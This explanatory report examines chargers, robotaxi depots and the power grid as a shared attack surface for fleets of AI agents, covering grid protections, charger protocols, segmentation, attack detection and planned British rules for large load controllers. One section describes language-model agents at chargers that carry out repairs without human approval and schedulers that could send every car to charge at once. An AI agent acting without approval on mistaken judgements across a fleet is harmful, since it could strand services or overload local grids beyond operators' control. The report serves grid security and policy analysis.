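# Chargers, depots and the power grid as an attack surface for fleets of AI agents

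## What fleets of AI agents share: chargers, depots and the grid

Driverless cars, warehouse robots and delivery machines run on batteries, which they recharge from equipment that many of them share. A fleet is a large group of similarly designed machines that run the same software and take instructions from a common system. An agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a robot, or a program that decides when each vehicle in a fleet will charge. A charger is the fixed equipment that supplies power to a vehicle or robot. It has its own computer and usually a network connection. A depot is a site where a fleet is parked, charged and serviced.

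The most obvious danger from such a machine is direct physical injury, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a robot arm crushing a hand. These harms can be serious, but they are limited to what one machine can reach. Charging equipment can affect a wider area. A two-tonne car moving at 50 kilometres per hour carries about 0.05 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, and a 120-kilowatt charger delivers that much in under two seconds. Almost all of it goes harmlessly into a battery. But a depot may have dozens of these chargers and share power lines with its neighbours, and a company that can send a command to one charger can often send it to a thousand.

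There are three broad views of what should stop a fault or a bad command from spreading along that chain. The first is that existing electrical protections are enough, chiefly protective relays (devices that measure current, voltage or frequency and open a breaker when the reading passes a limit) and the reserve power that grid operators keep ready. The second is that effort should go into securing the software, including through segmentation, which means dividing a control system so that breaking into one part does not give command of the rest. The third is that there should be physical limits enforced by equipment that the agents' software cannot command or reprogram, such as an interlock, which prevents a dangerous action unless a physical condition is met. Judging between these views requires knowing something about the equipment and who commands it.

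### From the grid to the battery

Electricity leaves a power station on high-voltage lines. At a substation, transformers lower the voltage for local distribution, and another transformer at or near the depot lowers it again. Inside the depot, the current passes through switchgear, cabinets of breakers that split the supply into separate circuits and can cut each one off. It then flows to the chargers and the vehicles' batteries.

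Hosmer and Dougherty (2026), in *LAXREV*, describe a depot for ride-hail cars that the charging company Terawatt Infrastructure built near Los Angeles International Airport. The cars there have human drivers, but the electrical layout would suit driverless cars equally well. The utility supplies the site at 480 volts from its own transformers on the premises. The main switchgear feeds 29 fast chargers, each of which can deliver 120 kilowatts to one vehicle or 60 kilowatts to each of two.

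Several organisations are involved in charging the cars. A grid operator balances supply and demand across the region. The local utility runs the substation and the lines, and it finally switched on the power at the Los Angeles site. Terawatt operates everything on the site's side of the grid connection, and its software collects data from the chargers. The chargers' manufacturer supplied the equipment and helped Terawatt start it up. The ride-hail companies lease the stalls and send the cars. In each car, a battery-management computer determines how much current the battery will accept.

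Robotaxi fleets can split the work among more companies. Another company, Moove AV, dispatches Waymo's cars in Phoenix, according to Axios' *What's next in robotaxis*, and a unit of Lyft is building a depot for Waymo in Nashville. No company in these arrangements controls the whole path from the grid to the battery, and a fault that starts in one company's equipment may first show up in another's.

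A charging operator is a company that monitors and commands many chargers from a central system, as Terawatt does. A load controller is any organisation that can remotely raise or lower the electricity use of many devices. Load controllers include charging operators and, for example, a company that adjusts thousands of home heat pumps.

### Inside a charger

*Inside the EVSE Infrastructure*, a guide from the electronics distributor Mouser, lists the parts of a basic charger as a main relay that switches the vehicle's power on and off, a control module that operates the relay, and a small power supply for both. In more powerful units, the switch is a contactor, a heavy relay that can interrupt large currents. A current sensor measures the flow through the cable so that the charger's computer can bill for the electricity and shut it off if the current gets too high. The operator or manufacturer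 can usually replace the charger's firmware, its built-in software, over the network.

Batteries store direct current and the grid supplies alternating current, so charging requires a converter. With a slow charger, the converter is inside the car, and the charger is little more than a supervised switch. A fast charger contains the converter and feeds direct current straight to the battery, so its electronics have far more influence over what the battery receives.

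Before charging starts, the charger has to signal its current limit to the vehicle. In alternating-current charging, it does this with a pulsed signal on a dedicated wire, the control pilot. The share of each cycle for which the pulse is on encodes the largest current the charger can supply, up to 80 amperes, as Cherifi explains in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026). The vehicle may then draw any current up to that limit. According to Texas Instruments (2022), the limit depends mainly on the charger's conductors, relays and contactors. The vehicle, however, relies on the charger's electronics to signal it correctly.

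The plug also provides protection. According to the State of Utah's description of the common American connector, no power flows until the power pins have mated and the signal pins have made contact. When someone pulls the plug out, the signal pins separate first, and the current stops before the power pins separate, which prevents an electric arc. The charger is then in its safe state, the condition a system returns to when something goes wrong. The safe state is normally power off for a charger and usually a controlled stop for a moving vehicle.

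### The two communication standards

Fast charging requires the vehicle and charger to exchange more information than a pulsed signal can carry, and every networked charger also has to report to its operator. The charger manufacturer ABB (2024) describes these as two separate exchanges. The vehicle sends a power request that the charger must interpret before delivering power, and the charger exchanges data with its operator about payment, the session's progress and any problems.

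ISO 15118 is the main international standard for communication between vehicle and charger. It lets a car identify itself with digital certificates as soon as it is plugged in, so the driver needs no card or app. It also lets the car and charger negotiate a charging schedule based on the grid's condition and the car's departure time. Its newer edition covers power flowing back from the car to the grid and, as the German testing organisation TÜV NORD notes, wireless charging and charging robots. The last two matter a good deal to a fleet with no drivers to plug in the cars.

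OCPP, the Open Charge Point Protocol, connects the charger to the operator's central system. The operator can use it to authorise a session, read the meter, diagnose a problem, install new firmware or set how much power the charger may deliver. Open Charge Alliance's *OCPP*, a page from the industry body that publishes the protocol, lists three current versions. Version 1.6 dates from 2015 and is still widely used. Version 2.0.1, from 2020, is incompatible with 1.6, so an operator must change the software at both ends to upgrade. Version 2.1 adds control of two-way power, and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it as an international standard in November 2025, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Open Charge Point Protocol 2.1* (2025).

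OCPP 1.6 supports encryption of the link but does not enforce it, whereas 2.0.1 requires it (Bean and Manias, *Cybersecurity of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*, 2026). The difference matters because one organisation can use OCPP to command many chargers at once, while ISO 15118 governs one cable at a time. A mistaken or malicious instruction sent over OCPP can reach every charger the operator runs.

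### Frequency, balance and the N-1 rule

A grid stores very little electricity in its wires, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The grid frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles, shows whether it does. It is nominally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Conventional generators on one grid all turn in step. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from their heavy spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

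NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a guide from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares an interconnected grid to connected water tanks. Generators are the pumps that fill the tanks, customers draw the water off, and the water level is the grid's frequency. Because the tanks are connected, a pump failure in one place lowers the level everywhere, but it lowers it less because the other pumps make up part of the loss. North America has four such grids. In each, organisations called balancing authorities adjust generation, and sometimes demand, to keep the frequency steady.

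The margins for grid frequency are narrow. Britain's operator, NESO, tries to keep the frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz in ordinary conditions and must normally keep it between 49.5 and 50.5. If it falls to 48.8, automatic disconnection of customers begins. NESO's director of system operations reported that during a heatwave in June 2026, with little wind and some gas plants unavailable, the frequency ranged from 49.66 to 50.23 hertz and no customer lost supply (Dyke, in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*).

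Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which means running the grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. The rule does not guarantee that the grid can withstand two such losses close together, as happened in Britain on 9 August 2019. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* (2019), written within days of the event, recounts how an offshore wind farm lost 790 megawatts of output and a gas power station lost 660 megawatts less than a minute apart. The grid could have handled either loss alone, but together they exceeded what appears to have been the largest single loss the operator was covering. The frequency dropped below 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment disconnected some customers to keep the rest supplied.

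The European regulation on grid operation, published on EUR-Lex, distinguishes the failure of a single element from an "exceptional contingency", in which several failures occur together from a common cause. Ordinary machines fail at different times for different reasons, and any one failure barely affects the grid. But machines in a fleet that run the same software can all do the same thing at the same moment, so their software can be the kind of common cause that the N-1 rule leaves out. Whether this would matter to the grid depends on how much power the machines draw.

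### How much power a depot draws

Brett Hauser, as chief executive of the depot builder Voltera, told Axios that a robotaxi depot needs between 4 and 12 megawatts. Axios' *Robotaxi infrastructure draws investor rush* (2026) repeats the upper figure. The portfolios of Voltera and its competitor Terawatt average near the bottom of that range. Voltera's first ten sites had 40 megawatts in total, or 4 each on average. Terawatt has more than 50 properties and over 200 megawatts at various stages of development, according to the trade publication EVwire, which also works out to about 4 megawatts per property. The Los Angeles depot would draw about 3.5 megawatts with all 29 chargers at full output.

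The number of vehicles this can supply depends on how fast each one charges. The table assumes that the whole supply goes to charging and ignores conversion losses, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower.

| Power per vehicle | Vehicles at once, 4 MW depot | Vehicles at once, 12 MW depot |
|---|---|---|
| 60 kW (a Los Angeles charger shared by two cars) | 66 | 200 |
| 120 kW (the same charger with one car) | 33 | 100 |
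| 350 kW (the fastest class of car charger) | 11 | 34 |

A Brooklyn hub that Revel, another charging company, built for human ride-hail drivers falls between the last two rows, with 7 megawatts for 25 stalls, or 280 kilowatts each. Some sites will have more stalls, such as a planned Tesla site in Chandler, Arizona, with 56 reserved for the company's own fleet, according to municipal filings reported by Electrek (2026). An operator can install more chargers than the supply could run at full output by using load management, software that shares a site's limited power among its chargers. In such a depot, software normally keeps the total power draw below the site's limit, and breakers cut the power if the software fails to do so.

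These quantities are small compared with a whole grid. Operators in continental Europe plan for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts in either direction, according to a document from Luxembourg's regulator, ILR (2025). A 12-megawatt depot is 0.4 per cent of that, and Terawatt's entire portfolio, much of it unbuilt and spread over more than a dozen American states, would come to about 7 per cent. No single depot can threaten a continental grid by switching on or off, but it could strain the local lines and substation, since 12 megawatts is enough to require utility upgrades before a depot can open.

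### Three scales of harm

At the smallest scale, too much current overheats a cable, and a damaged or badly charged battery can go into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature that ends in fire and toxic gas. Robots share this hazard with cars. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) notes that safety standards treat one kilowatt-hour as the threshold for a large battery, and that a single humanoid robot may carry several times as much. It adds that existing codes do not settle how a business should manage the "concentrated hazard of fleet charging", where many such batteries charge side by side.

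At a depot, a fire can spread between vehicles, or a loss of power can strand the fleet. Ming Maa, the head of Moove AV, said a robotaxi company needs four to six facilities in a mid-sized market, Axios reported. Losing one would remove a sixth to a quarter of the places where its cars can charge. The harm is mostly lost transport, which becomes serious if people depend on the robotaxis.

At the largest scale, the usual concern is a load-altering attack, a coordinated change in the electricity use of many devices that is intended to harm the grid. *Review of Electric Vehicle Charger Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Potential Impacts, and Defenses* (2022), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, puts the possible effects of attacks on charging anywhere from minor local trouble to "long-term national disruptions". The upper end of that range is a judgement about what could happen.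 Based on the power figures above, it would probably take far more chargers acting together than any depot contains.

### Three causes

Faults are the most familiar cause, and they are common. A part breaks or a program contains an error, without anyone intending it. Tables in Hosmer and Dougherty show that one charging port at the Los Angeles depot was available 99.96 per cent of the time between April and June 2025, yet 596 of 859 attempts to charge from it failed. Cherifi cites an analysis of more than 13 million European charging sessions in which about 15 per cent failed, mostly because of software and communication problems. Nearly all such failures leave a vehicle uncharged, which inconveniences the operator but endangers no one. Faults that let power flow when it should not are dangerous, but much rarer.

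An intruder is someone who gains control of a charger, a vehicle or an operator's central system and uses it for their own purposes. The central system is the most valuable target because it already sends commands to every charger on the network.

The remaining cause is the agents' own mistaken or misdirected actions. An agent with legitimate access may do harm because it has misread the situation or because someone gave it the wrong goal, even when all the equipment works and nobody has broken in. For example, a scheduling program might correctly judge that each vehicle, considered alone, should charge now, but be wrong to charge them all at once. Such errors could occur at the charger itself in a system Cherifi describes, which runs language models on small computers beside the charging equipment. The models diagnose faults and, when their confidence passes a threshold, carry out repairs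 without human approval. In controlled tests on 18,000 recorded incidents, the system resolved 78 per cent by itself, and 87.6 per cent of its diagnoses were correct.

That leaves about one diagnosis in eight wrong. Cherifi's example of a large network has 10,000 stations and 500 incidents a day, so the system would make about 60 wrong diagnoses daily. The confidence threshold is meant to keep the agent from acting on these, and many would be harmless even if it did. But if every station runs the same model, similar circumstances will tend to produce the same mistake at many stations, and the tests did not examine that.

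Published research deals mainly with faults, which belong to the older field of electrical safety, and intruders. The newer work on charging networks is overwhelmingly about intruders. *Securing the Electrified Future* (Pawlik, Wilk-Jakubowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 102 publications from 2017 to 2024 on attacks, their detection, and authentication. Its search terms selected for those subjects, so the review shows how large the literature on intruders has become, but not whether anyone has studied agents' errors. The 21 works surveyed by Bean and Manias also focus on intruders. Most train software to tell hostile activity from normal activity, and a detector trained this way may not flag a harmful command from an agent authorised to give it. The test rigs behind the most widely used dataset each contained a single charger, so they could not reproduce a mistake that a whole fleet makes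 at once. Bean and Manias do call for detectors that can recognise abnormal behaviour in trusted components, but they mean components that an intruder has taken over.

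## The view that existing electrical protections are enough

One argument for relying on existing protections is that grids already absorb many sudden disturbances. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a study for the British energy regulator Ofgem, notes that Britain's transmission network has hundreds of unplanned outages every year and that very few have cut off large numbers of customers. The protections behind this record work the same way whatever the cause. A breaker opens because the current is too high, and a reserve responds because the frequency has moved. On this view, a thousand chargers switching on together would be a familiar kind of disturbance, and only its size would matter, whether a bug, an intruder or an agent's bad plan caused it.

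### Breakers and ground-fault devices

The first protection to act is a breaker on the site, which opens one circuit when the current exceeds what the wiring can safely carry. It opens almost at once for a short circuit and after a delay for a mild overload. A ground-fault device compares the current flowing out to the charger with the current coming back. If they differ, some current is leaking to earth, possibly through a person, so the device cuts the circuit even if the total current is normal. When either device trips, only a charger or a group of chargers stops, and the vehicles attached to it go uncharged.

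Breakers also limit the effect any one site can have on the grid. NERC's *Potential Bulk Power System Impact of Electric Vehicle Chargers* (2024) gives the example of an American house with a 200-ampere supply. A 7-kilowatt charger uses about 15 per cent of that supply, and the breakers are normally sized to match it. Whatever the charger's software does, the house cannot draw much more than 48 kilowatts for long. A depot's main breakers would limit its draw in the same way if its load management failed.

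The vehicle offers some protection too. E-Mobility Engineering (2026) reported that when the Southwest Research Institute interfered with a slow charger so that it overcharged the test vehicle, the vehicle's battery-management system detected the excess power and disconnected.

None of these devices reacts to a charger that stays within its limits. Thousands of chargers could start at their normal power without tripping any site breakers, and protections further up the grid would then have to handle the combined effect.

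### Relays on lines

Protective relays guard the lines, cables and transformers outside the site. They measure current and voltage, and when they detect a short circuit or a dangerous overload, they quickly open the breakers that isolate the affected equipment. NERC treats a fault lasting 80 milliseconds as cleared normally and one lasting 220 milliseconds as a delayed clearance.

When electrical protection operates, it takes the line or transformer out of service. Customers with no other route to the grid lose their supply, and the power the line was carrying moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Engineers call a series of such failures a cascade.

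Operators use the N-1 rule to prevent cascades. They adjust the output of power stations in advance so that losing any one line would leave the others within their limits. They also have some time to correct an overload, because a line takes a while to heat up. Bell gives the example of an overhead line rated to carry one current indefinitely and a higher one for 20 minutes. If the current is between the two, control-room staff have 20 minutes to reduce it.

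### Automatic reserves

The grid's spinning rotors offset a sudden change in demand only for the first moments, and then reserves take over. These reserves are power stations, batteries and some large customers whose equipment measures the grid's frequency and adjusts output or consumption to counter the change, without instruction from a control room. In Britain, batteries now provide much of the fastest response.

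Grid operators size their reserves for a particular event. In the western United States, that event is the loss of two units at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, 2,740 megawatts in all, which customers should not notice (Western Interstate Energy Board, 2016). The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2012), bases its reserves on a "reference incident" and considers sudden losses of load as well as of generation. Grid planners are therefore already familiar with the idea that a large block of demand can appear or vanish in an instant.

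Reserves cost money, but using them doesn't require cutting off anyone's supply. The operator pays for capacity to stand ready, and sometimes pays extra power stations to run so that enough rotating mass stays on the system. In 2025, NESO proposed lowering the minimum energy stored in rotating machines by 15 per cent, which it estimated would save £96 million a year. Bell broadly agreed that costs could fall without unduly raising the risk, but found that NESO had not presented its evidence clearly enough.

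### Under-frequency load shedding

If the reserves run out, the frequency keeps falling until relays at substations start disconnecting blocks of customers in stages. This is called under-frequency load shedding, and it is the last automatic defence. Britain has eight stages, the first at 48.8 hertz, and the western American grid starts at 59.5 hertz.

These schemes deliberately cut off some customers to keep everyone else supplied. British generators must stay connected down to 47 hertz. Below that they may disconnect to protect themselves, and Bell thinks this would probably make a collapse of the whole grid inevitable. Load shedding therefore has to restore the balance before the frequency falls that far. It can correct a large shortfall. The North American standard, NERC's *PRC-006-5*, requires each scheme to work in simulations where generation falls short by up to 25 per cent of demand.

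### A worked example

Suppose a 50-hertz grid has a demand of 40,000 megawatts and its largest power station produces 1,500 megawatts. The operator holds 1,500 megawatts of automatic reserve, which delivers more power as the frequency falls and reaches full output at 49.5 hertz. Each drop of 0.1 hertz therefore adds 300 megawatts.

Now 5,000 fast chargers start drawing 120 kilowatts each at the same moment, which adds 600 megawatts. If the grid's rotating machines hold 150,000 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, the frequency begins to fall at

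(600 × 50) ÷ (2 × 150,000) = 0.1 hertz per second.

The reserve responds within a second or two. The frequency dips briefly, then settles at 49.8 hertz, 0.2 below normal, where the reserve matches the added demand. Over the following minutes the operator brings up other generation, the frequency returns to 50, and the fast reserve is available again. No customer loses power. If the largest station had failed instead, the frequency would have settled at 49.5, and customers would still have kept their supply.

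### The practical arguments

Even 600 megawatts is hard to assemble. All 5,000 chargers would need a vehicle plugged in with room in its battery, and at about 4 megawatts per depot they would fill 150 depots. In *Safeguarding Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, written for the Electric Power Research Institute, Chhaya (2021) called the effect of all installed charging on the grid "minuscule" and added that scattered stations also pose less risk to local lines. Charging has grown since then, but Bell reached a similar judgement about Britain this year. As he understands it, electric cars and heaters that respond together to a price change already visibly affect the grid's frequency, but the changes are not yet large enough to require much extra reserve.

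Simulations of deliberate attacks give the view some support. *Securing Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (Johnson, Carroll and Varriale, 2022) reports that the effects on the western American grid were "concerning but generally manageable" for the events studied, although the project's security tests suggested that an intruder could coordinate many chargers. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) examines similar attacks through household appliances on a model of a large North American grid.

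Differences among devices should also weaken their combined effect. In one set of laboratory tests that NERC describes, chargers responded to the same voltage dip in six broadly different ways. Some barely changed their power, while others cut it and recovered at different speeds. A disturbance that reaches all of them will therefore not change demand in a single, uniform step.

This argument is weaker for a fleet, whose machines are similar by design. It also applies better to accidents than to commands, because two chargers that respond differently to a voltage dip may both stop when instructed to. Variety is declining even among private cars. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's grid operator, warns that smart charging makes cars act together when they follow the same tariff or software.

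An attacker who can open a substation's breakers directly has no need to take over thousands of vehicles. Most earlier attacks on power grids targeted the utilities' own control systems, according to researchers quoted in Dark Reading's *Electrical Grid Attack via IoT Devices Successfully Simulated*. But the same researchers point out that customers' devices are much less protected than those systems, so chargers may still appeal to an attacker who cannot break into the control systems.

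### The public record

As of December 2026 there appears to be no public case of anyone using chargers to destabilise a grid. The attacks on charging that Utility Dive described in 2022 mostly sought customers' personal and financial data or disrupted charging itself. Attacking the grid this way may be difficult or unattractive, or there may simply have been too few chargers to make it worth the effort. Companies also disclose little about the attacks they suffer, so some cases may not be public.

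Other large loads have tested the protections by accident. NERC reported that about 1,500 megawatts of American data centres disconnected at once in 2024 after a line fault, and the grid kept running. NERC's *State of Reliability Overview* (2025) found the North American system "highly reliable", with its frequency response stable or improving. By June 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC judged that the grid had again performed reliably in 2025 but that new risks were reducing the margin for error.

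### The objection that these protections were built for accidents

No operator can afford reserves for everything that might happen. Sygensys explains that the rules instead list a reasonable set of severe events that the grid must survive. The choice depends on how likely each event is, and the usual way to estimate the chance of two failures together is to multiply their separate chances. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given hour, both will happen in the same hour about once in a million hours, or 114 years, so an operator can reasonably leave that combination off the list.

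Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures is valid only if the failures are independent, and a common cause makes them far more likely to coincide. Bell observes that the events that triggered load shedding in Britain over the past 20 years all involved related failures. His examples of related events include flexible demand that switches in response to one price signal. The calculation hardly makes sense for an attack, because the intruder chooses which failures to combine and may choose a combination because the operator has not prepared for it.

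A further difficulty is that an intruder who still controls a group of chargers after one attack can use them to attack again, whereas a broken power station stays out of service. The N-1 rule assumes that the operator has time to restore the grid's margins between one failure and the next, and a discharged battery cannot support the frequency again until it has recharged.

The worked example also treated the grid as a single point. But demand changes at particular locations, and reserves that respond to frequency do not relieve an overloaded transformer nearby. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) argues that lines and transformers may still overload in countries whose reserves exceed all the load an attacker could move. Relays would then disconnect the equipment to protect it, and the customers it supplies could lose power. Chhaya concedes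 a similar point about megawatt-scale charging sites, which he thinks need local capacity sized for the worst case and several layers of protection.

### The reply

Defenders of existing protections can accept most of this and answer that operators should plan for more events. If one company's software can switch 2,000 megawatts, the operator can treat that company like a 2,000-megawatt power station and buy reserve to match. Operators can prepare for local overloads similarly. *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks* (MAD stands for manipulation of demand) presents methods for setting power stations' output so that no line overloads immediately after such an attack, and for checking beforehand that operators could quickly clear a temporary overload. Both extend the ordinary N-1 method to a new event, but they make the grid more expensive to run.

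If the preparation is not enough, the grid can still shed load. On the invented grid above, a scheme that meets the North American standard could correct a shortfall of 10,000 megawatts, nearly 17 times the power of the block of chargers in the example. A successful attack would then probably cause a partial blackout lasting perhaps an hour, which is bad but far less severe than a national collapse.

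The strength of this reply depends on whether the last defence still works as designed, and Bell is not sure that it does in Britain. Many neighbourhoods now contain solar panels and other small generators, so a relay that disconnects a neighbourhood also disconnects generation and reduces the load on the grid by less than planned. He recommends a review of the whole scheme during 2026. He also points out that the controls on modern grid equipment, once electrical or mechanical, are now largely digital, and that the same software error could be present in many places. To that extent, the grid's protections have the same weakness as the fleets they are meant to contain.

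The load from charging is also growing. Sygensys calculated that if 2 per cent of Britain's home chargers switched on together in 2035, they would add between 1,700 and 3,600 megawatts, depending on how many electric cars there are by then. The upper figure is well above the combined loss from the wind farm and gas power station in August 2019. In a simulation by NERC, suddenly losing one manufacturer's vehicles did little harm when there were few electric cars, but might have led to a cascade when there were many.

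The existing protections therefore look adequate for the frequency of a large grid at today's levels of charging, but it is less certain that they are adequate for local lines. To keep them adequate, operators would need to know how much load a single company or program can switch, and where. NESO does not yet have this information. Bell understands that even its figure for total demand is an estimate, and he recommends reliable real-time measurement of power flows at every point where the transmission network supplies a local network.

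## The view that charging software and its operators must be secured

A country can try to make a charging operator's software harder to misuse, instead of paying for reserves to absorb whatever that software might do. Supporters consider this cheaper because each operator has one central system to defend and a repair there protects every charger it controls, whereas extra reserves have to stand ready all year. DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation by Britain's energy department, puts the cost to business of security rules for the largest load controllers at about £40 million over ten years. By comparison, NESO expected to save £96 million a year by requiring less energy in rotating machines. The comparison is loose, because rotating machines also protect the grid against ordinary breakdowns, which security rules do little to prevent.

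Secure software can also stop trouble earlier than a relay can. If the charger rejects a bad command, no line overloads and nobody loses power. This applies to both neighbourhood transformers and the national grid.

### Connections, certificates and updates

Encryption scrambles the messages between a charger and its central system so that nobody else on the network can read or secretly change them. Authentication lets each end confirm the other's identity, which stops an outsider from posing as the operator. Chargers that use the older version of OCPP have these protections only if the operator has turned them on.

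Authentication usually depends on certificates. Each charger holds a secret key, and an authority trusted by both sides issues a digital certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to that charger. When the charger connects, it uses the secret key to answer a fresh challenge, which is impossible without the key. If someone steals or tampers with a charger, the operator can cancel its certificate without disabling the others. Cancelling one certificate is not enough if a manufacturer gives every charger the same key, because a thief who extracts it from one charger can impersonate them all. Certificates also expire, and a missed renewal could cut thousands of working chargers off from their operator.

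Signed firmware works on a similar principle. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature for each update, and the charger checks the signature before installing the file. An altered file fails the check, but a genuine file passes even if it contains a serious mistake. A malicious file also passes if an intruder got into the manufacturer's systems before the file was signed. This happened in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, when customers installed infected updates that carried the company's valid signature. The UK government's *Large load controllers*, a factsheet on its planned rules, cites that case as a reason for regulation. Manufacturers can limit the damage by sending each update to a few chargers first and waiting before sending it to the rest.

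Encryption, certificates and signatures do not fix flaws in the charger's own software, and entrants in hacking contests have repeatedly used such flaws to take over chargers.

### Limiting the effect of one command

Segmentation is meant to limit the damage when an intruder gets in. An operator with 600 megawatts of chargers might divide them evenly among ten systems, each with its own keys and staff accounts, so that someone who broke into one would control only 60 megawatts. The German study *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* proposes this approach for charging networks.

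The systems have to be separate in practice as well as in design. Ten copies of the same program have the same flaws, and a shared login service or update server can give an intruder a route to all ten. Separation is harder for fleets because a program that decides where every car should charge needs some influence over every depot. If it can command all ten systems, an error in it can affect them all.

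If each charger waits for a random time before it starts or stops, a command that reaches thousands of them changes demand gradually. In the earlier example, 5,000 chargers added 600 megawatts in an instant. With random delays of up to ten minutes, demand would have risen by about 1 megawatt a second, slowly enough for power stations to keep pace. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require such a delay in new home and workplace chargers. They do not apply to public or rapid chargers, so the fast chargers in a robotaxi depot would not need one.

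After ten minutes, though, all 5,000 chargers are running and the extra demand is still 600 megawatts. The delay gives the grid time to respond, but it does little to protect a local transformer that cannot carry the final load. Chargers that help steady the grid's frequency have to react within seconds, so they need an exemption. The delay is also part of the charger's software, so a faulty or malicious update could remove it.

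### Detecting harmful requests from trusted equipment

Authentication establishes who sent a request, but not whether the request is sensible. Chen, Jacob and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates*, point out that an intruder who controls an authorised component can still send correctly formed requests. They therefore want both secure connections and software that watches for abnormal behaviour.

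Detection is difficult because honest drivers also behave unpredictably. The researchers used records of 1,213 real charging sessions at the California Institute of Technology, in which drivers changed their energy request or departure time 51 times. One driver halved the energy requested, and another raised it by half. A detector that treated every change as hostile would reject many legitimate requests.

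Their preferred detector has two parts. One learns from normal sessions what a plausible request looks like, and the other learns what a plausible change looks like. The detector combines their results into a score and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. The researchers chose this design from 22 families of detector, then tested it on unseen sessions and 1,505 simulated attacks. It caught 1,060 of the attacks, about 70 per cent, and wrongly flagged 12 of 252 normal requests. It accepted all nine of the drivers' genuine changes. Several other detectors raised no false alarms but caught fewer than half of the attacks.

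At an error rate of 12 in 252, staff on a large network handling 10,000 requests a day would have to look into nearly 480 false alarms daily. If the system blocked flagged requests automatically, some drivers would return to uncharged cars. Chen and colleagues therefore treat detection as an aid to the operator's decisions.

The result may not carry over to robotaxis. A fleet's requests could be more regular than those of human drivers, which would make odd ones easier to spot, but a scheduling program might also revise hundreds of requests at once for a good reason. The test covered neither case. All the attacks were simulated, and none came from an opponent who adapted to the detector. A detector that scores requests one at a time can also miss ordinary requests that add up to a harmful total, whether they come from an attack or from a scheduling agent that mistakenly sends every car to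 charge at once. The researchers have left synchronised attacks on many sessions to a separate study.

### Britain's rules for large load controllers

No British law currently sets cybersecurity requirements for load controllers. The government wants consumers to be able to shift 10 to 12 gigawatts of demand by 2030, up from 2.5 gigawatts in 2023, and companies would control much of this remotely. DESNZ and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, concluded that voluntary codes were unlikely to provide enough protection.

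The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which already apply to essential services such as energy, water and transport. Under the government's plan, the regulations would cover any organisation that can control 300 megawatts or more of certain devices in Great Britain, including electric cars, public and private chargers, electric heating and batteries.

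DESNZ developed the threshold with NESO, reasoning that the misuse of 300 megawatts could affect the grid if it was already vulnerable. On a normal day it probably would not, since NESO holds reserves for the sudden loss of much larger power stations. In a hypothetical example in the UK government factsheet, malware disables the systems of a company controlling 500 megawatts while NESO is already managing difficult conditions. Demand drops suddenly and automatic reserves respond. According to the factsheet, better defences might have contained the attack, and an early warning might have prevented widespread disconnections. The factsheet includes no simulation to show how likely those disconnections would be.

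Under draft guidance from DESNZ (2026), a company checks whether it reaches the 300-megawatt threshold by adding up the manufacturer-stated maximum power of every device it manages, however little power the devices normally use. For example, 6,000 public chargers of 50 kilowatts each would reach the threshold. So would 2,500 chargers like those at the Los Angeles depot, or about 86 such depots. Where load management keeps a site below the combined rating of its chargers, this method overstates what the site could draw. DESNZ accepts that in order to have a measure that works the same way for every company.

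Companies above the threshold would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage their risks and report serious incidents. The Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would also extend reporting to significant security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service, so regulators could learn of an intruder before the intruder shifted any electrical load.

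### The draft assessment framework and the licence

The regulations do not prescribe particular techniques. Ofgem would use the Cyber Assessment Framework to help judge companies. The framework has 14 principles under five objectives: managing risk, protecting against attack, detecting attacks, limiting their impact, and dealing with other risks such as poor physical security. In June 2026 DESNZ consulted on the Tier 1 profile, a version for large load controllers that sets the level a company should reach on each outcome. Companies would assess themselves every year, send the results to Ofgem and undergo outside audits. The profile is not binding in itself, but Ofgem could act against a company whose measures were inadequate. DESNZ shares the target levels only on request because it considers them sensitive.

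To write the profile, DESNZ listed ways the load control system could suffer an unacceptable loss, scored them by threat and impact, and matched them with defences. It had no real attacks on load controllers to learn from, and it concentrated on household devices. It also lowered some of the original targets because it judged them too demanding for such a varied industry. The profile may be less suited to a depot of fast chargers than to a company that manages home heat pumps.

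Smaller companies would come under a separate licence. *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*, a summary of the proposals by the law firm CMS, notes that the licence sets no minimum size for companies. A company above 300 megawatts that also controls household devices would also need this licence, but would follow the NIS rules for security.

| | Planned licence | Planned NIS rules |
|---|---|---|
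| Who is covered | Companies that control household-scale devices, or sell that service to households and small businesses | Organisations that control 300 MW or more of the listed devices in any setting |
| Security standard | Tier 2 profile, with the same outcomes at mostly lower levels | Tier 1 profile |
| Sanctions | Fines or loss of the licence | Penalties under the NIS Regulations |
| Planned deadline | Licence compulsory by the end of 2027 | Tier 1 profile met by the end of 2029 |

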